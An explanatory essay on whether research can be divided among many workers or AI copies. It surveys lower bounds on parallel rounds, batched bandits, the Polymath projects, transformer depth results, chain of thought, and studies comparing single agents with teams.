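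In a space with a million dimensions, a point chosen without knowledge of a direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to it. The terms for unknown directions are therefore all close to zero before the handicaps are applied. The first unknown direction has the smallest handicap, so its term ends up the largest of these. An answer reveals only the largest term overall, so no question in a round can reveal more than the first unknown direction, and finding *N* directions takes about *N* rounds. Asking more questions makes it more likely that one will happen to point along a later direction, but the handicap only has to grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of questions to offset this.

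Balkanski and Singer (2018), initially unaware of Nemirovski's work, proved a similar result for ordinary (Euclidean) distance in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*. For problems with *n* variables, up to about *n*^(1/3) rounds, no method that asks polynomially many questions per round is guaranteed to converge faster than standard methods that ask one question per round. In the worst case, halving the error takes four times as many rounds, whether each round has one question or a million. Bubeck and colleagues extended the range to about √*n* rounds, which is 1,000 for a million variables.

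Beyond that point, parallel questions help. To reach an accuracy of 0.001 with a million variables, gradient descent takes about a million rounds of one question each. Bubeck and colleagues give a method that takes about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is 100 times faster, but by their estimate the method asks about 10^16 questions in total, or a trillion per round. They conjecture that no method can use substantially fewer rounds, but leave open whether one could use fewer questions.

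Diakonikolas and Guzmán Paredes proved limits for many other settings, including smooth functions, in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*. These results all concern the worst function in a large family, which the prover designs to reveal one direction per round. Balkanski and Singer mention two kinds of case where parallelism is known to help. If the function is a sum of many parts, processors can compute the slopes of different parts at the same time, as developers do when they train AI models on batches of examples. And if there are only a few variables, it is practical to ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

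### Tasks that need only a few rounds

Some tasks that people used to do one step at a time can be done in very few rounds. Suppose we want to place a fixed number of sensors among *n* possible sites so that they cover as much area as possible. A new sensor adds less when others already cover some of its area. Functions with such diminishing returns are called *submodular*. The usual method adds the sensor that covers the most new area, measures again, and repeats. It covers at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest area possible, but takes as many rounds as there are sensors to place.

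*The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) showed that about log *n* rounds (20 for a million sites) are enough to reach a third of the optimum. The best earlier methods could need a number of rounds proportional to *n*. The new method adds many sensors at a time, sampled from those that still look useful. The paper also proved that no method can guarantee even a small constant fraction of the optimum in substantially fewer than log *n* rounds.

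Later methods came close to 63% in a polylogarithmic number of rounds, but closing the remaining gap takes more rounds. Li, Liu and Vondrák proved in *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* (2020) that *r* rounds leave a shortfall of order 1/*r*, so halving the shortfall takes about twice as many rounds. If the number of sensors is unlimited but adding one can do harm, *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (2018) gives a method that needs only a fixed number of rounds, however large *n* is.

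Clinical trials can also work with few rounds. Doctors want to learn which of several treatments works best while giving the worse ones to as few patients as possible. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after the slot machines a gambler might try in turn. The *regret* is the number of successes lost by not giving everyone the best treatment. Looking at every result before treating the next patient would take a million rounds for a million patients.

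A trial with two treatments and only four rounds, or batches, does nearly as well, because after *m* patients one can usually notice a difference in success rates larger than about 1/√*m*. So if both treatments are still in the trial, giving a patient the worse one lowers their chance of success by at most about 1/√*m*. The table uses this rule of thumb and ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

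| Batch | Patients in the batch | Largest likely loss per patient | Largest likely loss in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 62,400 | 0.025 | 1,560 |
| 3 | 336,000 | 0.0040 | 1,330 |
| 4 | 600,000 | 0.0016 | 950 |

The total loss is about 5,400. By the same rule, checking the results after every patient gives a loss of about 2,000, so 999,996 further rounds would reduce the loss by less than a factor of three. The batches have to grow quickly, because a large batch is safe only once the doctors have ruled out large differences.

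Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues worked out the theory for two treatments in *Batched bandit problems* (2015). Gao and colleagues proved in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) that, for any fixed number of treatments and *T* patients, about log log *T* batches are enough for the best possible worst-case regret, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million patients, log log *T* is about 4. If the treatments differ by a fixed amount, about log *T* batches are enough to achieve much lower regret. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives methods that work for any number of batches between these two, and extends them to other kinds of bandit problem.

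In *best-arm identification*, the aim is only to identify the best treatment, and regret along the way doesn't matter. A single round can be enough for this. With a million candidates, one can test each often enough that probably none looks better than the best one by luck. The number of tests per candidate then has to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Alternatively, one can test all candidates a few times, drop the worse half, test the rest twice as often, and repeat. This takes about 20 rounds but wastes fewer tests on poor candidates. With more testers, one can run the extra tests in parallel and use fewer rounds.

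Economists reached similar conclusions about industrial projects. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force to run competing projects in parallel when it seeks large technical advances, doesn't know which approach is best and can build prototypes cheaply. Scherer (2007), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that mixing parallel and successive attempts is more profitable, but that allowing more than two successive periods adds little.

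In bandit problems and best-arm identification, the set of questions stays fixed, and earlier answers affect only how often to ask each one. In pointer chasing, each answer determines which question to ask next. The number of possibilities is therefore a poor guide to the number of rounds. A task with a million candidates may need one round, while a chain of 20 pointers needs 20 rounds.

### Free thinking and a fixed list of questions

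The query model doesn't count the thinking done between rounds, so a problem that needs few rounds can still take a long time. Solving a time-lock puzzle takes no rounds at all, although it may take decades. Proving a theorem from known axioms also takes no rounds, however long the proof takes to find.

Lower bounds on rounds still hold, because thinking and communication can only add time. Methods that save rounds are less certain to save time, because coordination can easily use up the time saved. In the search for a dose, all 1,000 processors need the new range before the second round. If one processor can broadcast it to all the others at once, the search takes two short rounds. If only one processor at a time can read a given memory cell, sharing the range takes about ten more steps, since the number of processors that have it can at most roughly double with each step. Snir proved that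 on such a machine, the time spent on coordination cancels nearly all the gain from asking many questions at once.

The model also fixes in advance which questions we can ask. The million boxes took 1,000 rounds because each question was about one box. If we could ask whether the prize is anywhere in a chosen group of boxes, one round would be enough. We could number the boxes in binary, which takes 20 digits, and for each digit ask whether the prize is in a box whose number has a 1 in that place. The 20 answers give the binary digits of the right box's number. No question depends on the answer to another, so we could ask all 20 in one round instead of asking 1,000 questions in each of 1,000 rounds. Laboratories do something similar when they test pooled blood samples for a rare disease.

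The chain of pointers would also take fewer rounds, 10 instead of 20, if a single question could reveal the entry two places ahead. The proofs above don't rule this out, because they assume a fixed list of permitted questions. Researchers who build a new instrument add to that list, so the old lower bound no longer applies to them.

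## The claim that some research cannot be divided

Writers who say that research can't be divided argue from the history of science, where discoveries seem to come in an order that money and staff can't change much, and from their experience of small research groups. They rarely start from theorems about rounds or circuits.

### Serial depth in the history of technology

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, attributes the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first to time, meaning the opportunity for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. He calls this opportunity "serial causal depth" and expects more of it to be worth more than extra people.

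Computers can perform a huge number of steps in sequence. A human neuron fires only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, although billions of neurons may take part. Yudkowsky estimates that if people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, they would have made about 10^12 statements one after another. A single 2013 processor could do a hundred times as many operations in a day, though each is far simpler than a statement.

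Yudkowsky's evidence that depth limits research is weaker. Intel could have hired twice as many researchers but didn't, and he infers that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to build on ones it hadn't made yet. If none of the useful discoveries had depended on others still to be made, twice as many researchers would have found them twice as fast. Carl Shulman suggested to him that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. Yudkowsky also thinks that science as a whole progressed about as much from 1930 to 1970 as from 1970 to 2010, even though there were far more scientists in the later period.

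Yudkowsky considers several explanations for why science gains so little from extra people. Problems may have become harder about as fast as fields grew. Science may be limited by serial depth, so that most of the extra scientists had nothing important to do. Or human institutions may have wasted them. Yudkowsky warns that sociology isn't his field, but he finds the institutional explanation most plausible, and adds that it wouldn't necessarily apply to an AI running on more hardware. So although he supplies much of the vocabulary for the claim that some research cannot be divided, he doesn't think serial depth is the main reason for the small gains.

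The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives serial depth as a reason to start some research early. Builders can't put up one storey of a skyscraper before the storey below it. If avoiding a catastrophe takes a long succession of deep results, an early start may be worth more than a large staff later. But Ord says he is less certain of this factor than of the others he discusses. The business examples he knows of suggest a head start of a couple of years at most, and people who start early may spend those years on the wrong problem.

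### A toy model of 1,000 person-years

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the idea with a toy model of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In the model, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, and adding people doesn't shorten any of them.

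The four long chunks can be done at the same time, so the depth is only 25 years, although the work is 1,000 years. Forty people are enough to finish in 25 years, because four of them can take the long chunks while the other 36 do five short pieces each. If each long chunk could start only after the previous one was finished, the depth would be 100 years, and ten people would be enough to finish in that time.

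| People | Years, with the four chunks side by side | Years, with the four chunks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 100 |
| 40 | 25 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 100 |

Soares's own use of the model requires the chunks to run at the same time. He says that if human-level AI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of divisible research. The original 26 years would be enough only if the four chunks overlapped.

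A tenth of the work is serial in both columns, but the largest possible speedup over one person is 40 in one and 10 in the other. The limit depends on how many separate chains the serial work forms, as well as how much of it there is. Researchers who worked ten times as fast would finish in two and a half years where the limit is 40, and in ten years where it is 10.

Soares bases his guess of 25 years on the history of theory. He doubts that a researcher could produce something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for several years to rework the concepts. He also thinks that fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that a new generation then learns enough to see what is wrong while still young enough to replace those concepts.

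Neither Einstein nor Grothendieck worked entirely alone. Marcel Grossmann helped Einstein with the geometry. David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in the summer of 1915, and by November he was close to the same equations. Grothendieck had Jean Dieudonné as a co-author and a seminar full of students and colleagues. Still, in each case these people mostly worked within a framework that one person had set up, and general relativity took Einstein about eight years even with help.

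One reader objected that nearly all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering sped up greatly in wartime. Another answered that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that many engineers would become useful once someone had worked out how to solve it in principle. On this view, the serial part is mainly the search for a good way to state the problem.

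In a companion piece, Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". People good enough to make progress tend to pursue their own ideas, so adding them to a team doesn't finish the original project much sooner. One researcher agreed and guessed, from experience in academia, that the odds of two competent people making each other more productive on a new problem are between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000.

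If that guess is right, the failure of small groups to stack is weak evidence about large ones. Ten people form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one good pair is between 4% and 20%. A thousand people form about half a million pairs, of which 500 to 2,500 would be good, and the difficulty would be finding them.

### Insight as the serial part

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the claim to large numbers of AI agents. Agents can share out routine work such as running assays and analysing data, but in Liang's view the insights that connect this work have to come one after another, because each depends on understanding the results of the last. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is serial insight, science could go at most ten times faster, because by Amdahl's law the speedup can't exceed one divided by the serial share of the work.

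Liang uses this to explain Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. A tenfold speedup would compress the century into ten years, but compressing it into five would require a serial share of only 5%. The 10% figure is just an illustration. As in Soares's model, the limit on the speedup would also be higher if the serial work formed several chains that could run at once.

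The claim that insight generation is "fundamentally serial" is an additional premise in Liang's paper, not a result of its formal model. The model represents a task as many roughly independent decisions, some of which a person has to make because an AI can't make them from what it already knows. Independent decisions can be shared among people, and Liang shares them when extending the model to teams. In the example without AI, one person needs about 5,000 units of time for a task that a team of 100 finishes in 100 units, half of which is spent on coordination.

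Liang accepts that faster thinking would get around the bottleneck. A system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of serial insight in a few days.

None of these authors proves a complexity result about research, defines a research task precisely enough for such a proof, or shows that no shorter chain of steps would lead to the same discovery. Liang says the paper is a framework, not a proof. Whether research could meet the formal definitions at all is a separate question.

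### Which obstacles remain for copies

The claim that some research cannot be divided combines three possible reasons: people need years to learn a field, one mind may have to hold the whole problem, and a result may depend on an earlier one. These reasons have very different implications for AI researchers that share a memory and start fully trained.

Years of learning are a serious obstacle only if every researcher has to go through them. Yudkowsky counts schooling among the inefficiencies of human science, and compares it unfavourably with "Xeroxing another copy of Einstein". Trammell (2026) similarly argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies of an AI can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs instantly. The number that can usefully work together may therefore jump, although he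 expects a ceiling to remain.

Copying AI researchers does less to shorten the wait for a new generation that Soares describes, because a copy is as attached to the old concepts as the original. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to give AI researchers more varied outlooks through further training. That would also take time, but probably much less than raising a generation of scientists.

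A chess game shows why it can help for one mind to hold the whole problem. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played against "the World", a team that chose its moves by vote. More than 50,000 people joined the team at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky thinks the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but still lost to one person partly because its members could communicate only in words. Someone who had analysed a position deeply could not copy that understanding into a hundred teammates and have each explore a different variation.

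Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *New report*, which announced his paper, raised a different difficulty. Dividing up the search is itself a hard problem, so a new member of a team of 5,000 would spend most of the time on moves that others had already considered.

AI copies can share understanding in a way that Kasparov's opponents could not. A developer can start a thousand copies from the same point in a line of thought, each with the whole problem in mind. Combining their findings is harder. Suppose each copy writes a one-page report that takes a minute to read. One copy would need almost 17 hours to read all 1,000 reports. If copies instead work in parallel to summarise the reports in groups of ten, and then summarise the summaries in the same way, the three rounds take 30 minutes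 of reading.

Combining summaries resembles adding numbers in pairs, except that a partial sum contains everything the next addition needs, while a summary may omit a detail needed to solve the problem. A shared memory doesn't fix this, because each AI copy still has to read whatever it uses. So problems whose partial results are hard to summarise still need one mind to hold everything.

Copying AI researchers does not remove the need to wait when one result depends on another. Trammell notes that AI experiments have this kind of serial depth, because parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts. More hardware allows more experiments to run at once but does not make each one shorter.

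But the history of a field can make such chains look longer than they have to be. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a certain conjecture about elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles proved enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem in the 1990s, so mathematicians had completed the last step of the argument before the step it depends on. They also routinely prove what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true.

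The fast method for carries in long addition uses the same trick. The trick works if the earlier step has few possible results and people can list them. Before electricity was discovered, nobody could have listed what it might turn out to be and designed a transistor for each possibility.

So only one of the three obstacles, dependence on earlier results, fully applies to copies. Soares doesn't say how much of each 25-year chunk is due to each obstacle, so his model gives no estimate of the depth for AI researchers, even if one accepts his figures for people.

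### Luck, talent and independent discovery

Some readers replied to Soares that long solitary projects may reflect luck or rare talent rather than a long chain of necessary steps. Suppose a certain kind of discovery takes a lone researcher 25 years on average. The timing could be pure luck, with the same chance of success at every moment. Or the discovery could take 20 years of necessary steps, followed by a search that depends on luck and takes five years on average.

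The average is the same in both cases, but extra researchers help much more if the discovery is all luck. In that case, 100 people working independently will make it after three months on average. If the 20 years of steps are necessary, they will need 20 years and about three weeks. We therefore can't infer from the fact that a great theory took someone a decade how long a hundred such people would have taken. The spread of times would be more informative, because about a third of lone researchers would succeed within ten years if it were all luck, and none would if the steps were necessary.

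A shortage of talent is an easier obstacle for AI, because a developer can run many copies of its best AI researcher. Copying helps less when progress depends on luck, because a hundred copies that all try the same approach make only one attempt.

In an online discussion of how to parallelize supposedly serial theory work, one participant proposed setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that 1% would succeed. If each team independently had a 1% chance, a hundred teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand would almost certainly have one. The person who started the discussion liked the plan but felt that it didn't quite answer the question, since it only has serial researchers working side by side. Another participant suggested relieving a researcher of cooking,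 gardening and searches for information. That would help by speeding up one person's serial work, without dividing it.

Independent discoveries of the same thing are further evidence that research does not depend on irreplaceable geniuses. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each came up with the theory of natural selection.

One would also expect multiple discoveries if results depend on earlier results, because nobody can take the next step until its prerequisites exist, and then several people can. Extra researchers may then mostly repeat one another's work. Newton had the main ideas of calculus about ten years before Leibniz, but Leibniz published first, in 1684, so without Newton other mathematicians would have learned of it about as early. Multiple discovery therefore weakens the argument that some research depends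 on rare minds, but somewhat supports the argument that it depends on a chain of earlier results.

### The Polymath projects

In January 2009, Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, began a direct test of dividing a conceptual problem among many people. He asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks" (Scientific American, *Problem Solved, LOL*). He invited anyone to post small, partial ideas as comments, and called the programme Polymath. ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019) contrasts this kind of problem with the search for ever larger prime numbers, which divides easily among thousands of computers.

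Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about a kind of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. By this theorem, if there are enough dimensions, any set that contains a fixed share of the squares, however small, must contain a complete line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved it in 1991 with tools from a distant field. According to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and "Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers"*, Gowers wanted a combinatorial proof for grids three squares wide and had outlined a strategy. Four days after the discussion opened, Terence Tao started a second discussion, about small numbers of dimensions, on his own blog.

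The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) reports that the first replies came from a university mathematician, an Arizona high school teacher and Tao. Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* reports that the project drew 27 participants and more than 800 comments, and that the team found a solution after 37 days. The solution worked for grids of any width, which was more than Gowers had asked for, and also gave a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, another well-known result. According to Inverse's *Dream Teams*, Gowers wrote that the process "is to normal research as driving is to pushing a car".

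This counts against the idea that one mind has to do the conceptual work alone. It is weaker evidence about whether thousands of researchers could share that work, because Gowers had hoped for a massive collaboration but Nielsen counts only 23 people who made notable contributions. Science News reports that the team shrank to a handful once a promising approach emerged. Nobody knows how long Gowers would have taken with one or two colleagues.

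The format also requires a lot of reading. The comments came to about 170,000 words, or 11 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, so each participant could read them all. If 10,000 people had each written as much as the average participant, the total would have been 63 million words, which would take one person about 4,200 hours to read.

Later projects had mixed results. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) reports that several began with as much energy as the successful ones but stalled because their first ideas ran into obstacles that nobody could overcome and too few people stayed involved.

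That retrospective is about Polymath8, which started from a theorem that Yitang Zhang had proved after years of working alone. Zhang had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. The group reduced this bound to 4,680 within a few months. James Maynard and Tao then independently found a better method, which the project used to reach 246. Here the group was very good at improving methods that individuals had found, whereas in the first Polymath project much of the new method came out of the discussion.

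## Evidence from AI models and teams of agents

Experimenters can run a thousand copies of an AI model or let one copy think ten times as long, which they can't do with a human researcher such as Gowers in the first Polymath project. A model's computation graph is also known exactly, so theorists can prove results about its depth.

### The depth of a single pass

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer changes every list by mixing in a weighted average of the others and doing further arithmetic. After the last layer, the model picks the next token. All the lists go through a layer at the same time, so a pass through 96 layers takes 96 steps, whether the text has 100 tokens or 30,000.

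The matching class of problems is *TC0*. Its circuits have a fixed number of levels and polynomially many gates. Besides "and", "or" and "not", they can use a majority gate, which gives a 1 only when the ones among its inputs outnumber the zeros. Majority gates make parity easy to compute, while circuits with a fixed number of levels need exponentially many gates without them. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least *k* bits are 1. The number of ones is odd exactly when, for some odd *k*, at least *k* bits are 1 but fewer than *k* + 1 are. A circuit can run all these tests at once, so computing the parity of a million bits takes about two million gates on four levels.

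A few levels of majority gates can also add up or multiply long lists of numbers, which is almost all a transformer layer does. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) credits William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, among others, with proving that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if its numbers have limited precision.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and we want to know their order after a long list of rearrangements. We can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so *n* rearrangements take log *n* levels. Theorists believe that no fixed number of levels is enough for lists of every length. If they're right, every transformer, because it has a fixed number of layers, will be unable to handle lists of some length in one pass.

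However, that length may be absurdly large. If each of 96 layers combined neighbouring pairs, the model could handle 2^96 rearrangements. The limit matters in practice only for tasks whose depth grows much faster than log *n*, such as evaluating circuits thousands of gates deep, if those have no shortcut.

### Adding depth by writing out steps

A language model writes one token, adds it to its input and runs again. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, which is known as *chain of thought*, each pass can build on the results of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues calculate that a model with 96 layers takes 96 sequential steps to read 32,768 tokens and more than three million to write that many. In the cups example, the model can write down the order after each rearrangement, so each pass has to apply only one.

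Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, showed in 2024 that a transformer allowed to write polynomially many tokens can do any computation that takes polynomial time. The text it has written serves the same role as the tape in Ladner's proof. The theorem shows that suitable parameter settings exist, but not that training will find them.

Written steps are also easier for people to check than the arithmetic between them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of operations a model can do without a readable step, and finds that it is at most 11,662 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that a similar measure has grown only slowly across openly available models. Models have therefore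 probably gained most of their recent depth by writing more.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues call a problem *parallel* if it is in NC, which they call by its equivalent name, TC, and *inherently serial* if it isn't. They hypothesize that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They name four kinds of problem that they think are inherently serial: running cellular automata, predicting the motion of many colliding bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

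The support for these examples varies a good deal. Predicting some cellular automata is P-complete, so the claim that they are inherently sequential depends only on NC being smaller than P. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about sequences of decisions under the same assumption. They use circuits of alternating "and" and "or" gates, for which it is P-complete even to estimate, within any fixed factor, the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1. From such a circuit they construct a game in which any near-optimal play reveals such an estimate. So unless NC equals P, no fast parallel method can play every game of this kind even approximately well. But they built the game around a circuit, and the decisions people care about may not have that structure.

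For mathematics, Liu and colleagues argue by analogy that a school word problem can be drawn as a graph of additions and multiplications, each using earlier results, much like the circuit value problem for arithmetic. The analogy covers carrying out a solution but not finding one, and the graph of a school problem is only a few steps deep. They also offer a rule of thumb that a problem is likely to be serial if its steps appear to form a chain like those in the circuit value problem. Long addition and the evaluation of planar monotone circuits both fit that description, yet both have shallow parallel methods.

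Liu and colleagues' main theorem is about *diffusion models*, which are best known for generating images. Such a model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. They show that these steps generally don't make the model capable of long chains of reasoning. If the network that removes the noise has fixed depth, the model can reliably solve only problems in TC0, however many steps it takes.

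The proof uses an earlier result that the error of a well-trained diffusion model falls roughly as *D*/*T*, where *T* is the number of steps and *D* is the number of dimensions in which correct outputs can vary. If *D* stays the same for larger problems, a fixed number of steps brings the output close enough. Each step runs a network of fixed depth, so a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a single, deeper network whose depth is also fixed.

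This network still depends on chance, so the proof lets many copies of it vote, each with different random numbers. If each copy is right 60% of the time, the majority of 1,000 copies is wrong at most about twice in a billion cases. With enough copies, some choice of random numbers gives the right answer for every input of a given length. Counting the votes takes one majority gate, so the depth hardly changes. (Finding that choice of random numbers may take exponential time, so the resulting circuits need not meet the uniformity condition.)

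The theorem may not cover diffusion models that write text, because longer texts can vary in more ways and *D* may therefore grow with length. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the opaque serial depth of one such model at up to 28.6 times that of a comparable transformer, or 1.1 times if people can read its intermediate drafts. These are upper bounds, and a task may use much less serial depth.

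| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A single pass of a transformer solves only problems in TC0 | Proved, for numbers of limited precision |
| Written steps allow any polynomial-time computation | Proved that suitable parameters exist |
| Diffusion steps don't lead out of TC0 | Proved, for well-trained models and outputs of fixed dimension |
| Some sequences of decisions are inherently serial | Proved if NC differs from P |
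| Answering mathematical questions is inherently serial | Conjectured |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their arguments. First, the arguments concern the worst cases of a problem, and a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up. Second, an approximate answer may be good enough. Nobody knows a shortcut for predicting where each particle in a room will be in ten seconds, but predicting the temperature doesn't require tracking the particles. Third, for problems outside P, the total amount of computation matters more than its depth. Searching for a proof of a given length is probably such a problem, and many copies can share the search.

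### One long chain or many short ones

The voting argument applies to language models too. If a thousand copies each write a few steps and then vote, the vote adds about one level, so the group is hardly deeper than one copy. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) used this argument to prove that no polynomial number of fixed-length chains can reliably find which of two points in a network is connected to a third, although one longer chain can. They assume that fixed-depth circuits can't solve every problem that a machine with very little memory can.

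They also tested the idea on a puzzle. The model sees a list of links that form two identical networks and has to work out which of two end points can be reached from a starting point. Each network is a row of junctions. From each junction, one path leads to the next junction in three links, another leads there in five, and a third is a dead end. The links come in random order with random labels, so nothing at a junction shows which path is which.

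Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers to write out a route through a network. Some learned from examples of shortest routes, and others from examples of depth-first search, which backs up whenever a path fails. On networks with five junctions, the models trained on shortest routes gave a valid route in 0.0% of cases, while those trained on depth-first search always gave one.

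A model that can't look ahead has to guess which way to go at each junction. Its chance of picking the shortest path is one in three at the first junction and one in four at each later one, because there it can also turn back along the path it didn't take to get there. Repeated attempts succeeded about as often as expected from these odds.

| Junctions | Chance that one guess finds the shortest route | Guesses for an even chance of success | Points a search visits, at most |
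|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 768 | 530 | about 50 |
| 10 | 1 in 786,432 | 545,000 | about 100 |

Doubling the chain's length therefore achieves as much as making about a thousand times as many guesses. This is the clearest experimental example that running more copies does not replace serial steps.

But the copies in this experiment couldn't share what they found. The puzzle is in NC. Copies with a shared memory could join known routes end to end, doubling the length of the longest known route in every round, so the shortest route through five junctions, which has 15 links, would take four rounds to find. The experiment therefore shows how weak independent guesses are, but it doesn't show that the task has to be done serially.

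Larger models behaved similarly. Three 32-billion-parameter models each had to write roughly a thousand tokens before they did better than chance, and running more copies helped only after that. Mirtaheri and colleagues add that once chains are long enough, running more copies becomes the more efficient way to improve, and that the best mix of longer chains and more copies may depend on the problem.

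Results on ordinary benchmarks are more mixed. Liu and colleagues cite experiments on competition mathematics in which longer reasoning beat a vote among short attempts that used the same number of tokens. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that independent attempts at mathematics and programming problems did better than successive attempts in which the model could see its earlier ones, mainly because later attempts tended to copy earlier ones.

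*Don't Overthink it* (2025) finds that, among several chains of reasoning for the same question, the shortest are more often right than the longest. This doesn't show that cutting a chain short would help, since a model may write at length because it is stuck. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), one attempt with reasoning and eight without scored within about a percentage point of each other on three sets of programming problems. The eight attempts took less than half as long as the single attempt on one set, but the single attempt was 1.64 times as fast on another.

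The value of extra attempts depends on whether anyone can tell which ones succeeded. *BatchParScale* (2026) summarises an earlier study, *Large Language Monkeys*, in which drawing many more samples helped most where a computer could check the answers. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the check. Five inexpensive models each wrote programs for 100 competition problems, each with a few public examples of correct input and output.

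| Method | Correct programs out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One program | 419 |
| Three programs, and the same model picks one | 376 |
| The same, but with the first program kept if the model fails to pick | 437 |
| Three programs, and the public examples decide | 453 |

The last three rows use the same programs, so their results differ only because of how one was chosen. When the selection method was poor, choosing from three programs gave worse results than having only one. An AI developer whose copies propose a thousand research ideas also has to choose well among them, and will often have nothing like the public examples to help.

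### Teams that divide the work

Agents in a team can divide a task and build on one another's results, which copies that only vote can't do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The teams had four kinds of organisation: agents working separately, agents under a coordinator, agents discussing the task as equals, and a mixture of the last two. The study tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation, all with the same prompts and tools and about the same total computation.

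| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team, from worst to best organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The financial tasks divide naturally. One agent can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third studies its operations, and a coordinator combines what they find. In the Minecraft tasks, agents make objects from materials, and each step changes what is available for the next. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and made it. A team split the same task among three agents, one for the recipe, one for the inventory and one for making the wall, although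 the first two jobs needed almost no work.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the degree to which later steps depend on earlier ones determines whether a team of agents helps. This is plausible, but they had no measure of that dependence that predicted the result. Their complexity score for each benchmark was supposed to include it, but the financial and Minecraft tasks scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. They called the financial tasks divisible and the Minecraft tasks sequential after examining how the agents had worked.

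The study also doesn't measure speedup. A team had about the same total budget as a single agent, so each of three agents had roughly a third of it. A developer who adds copies normally adds computing power too. The losses on Minecraft show that splitting a short chain of steps wastes work, which matters if computing power is scarce, but they don't show that a team with three times the budget would do worse than one agent or finish later.

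Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine for two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The number of exchanges grew roughly as the 1.7th power of team size. Their formula predicts about 157 exchanges for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. It comes from very small teams, though, and may not apply to a thousand agents, which people are unlikely to organise so that each talks to all the others.

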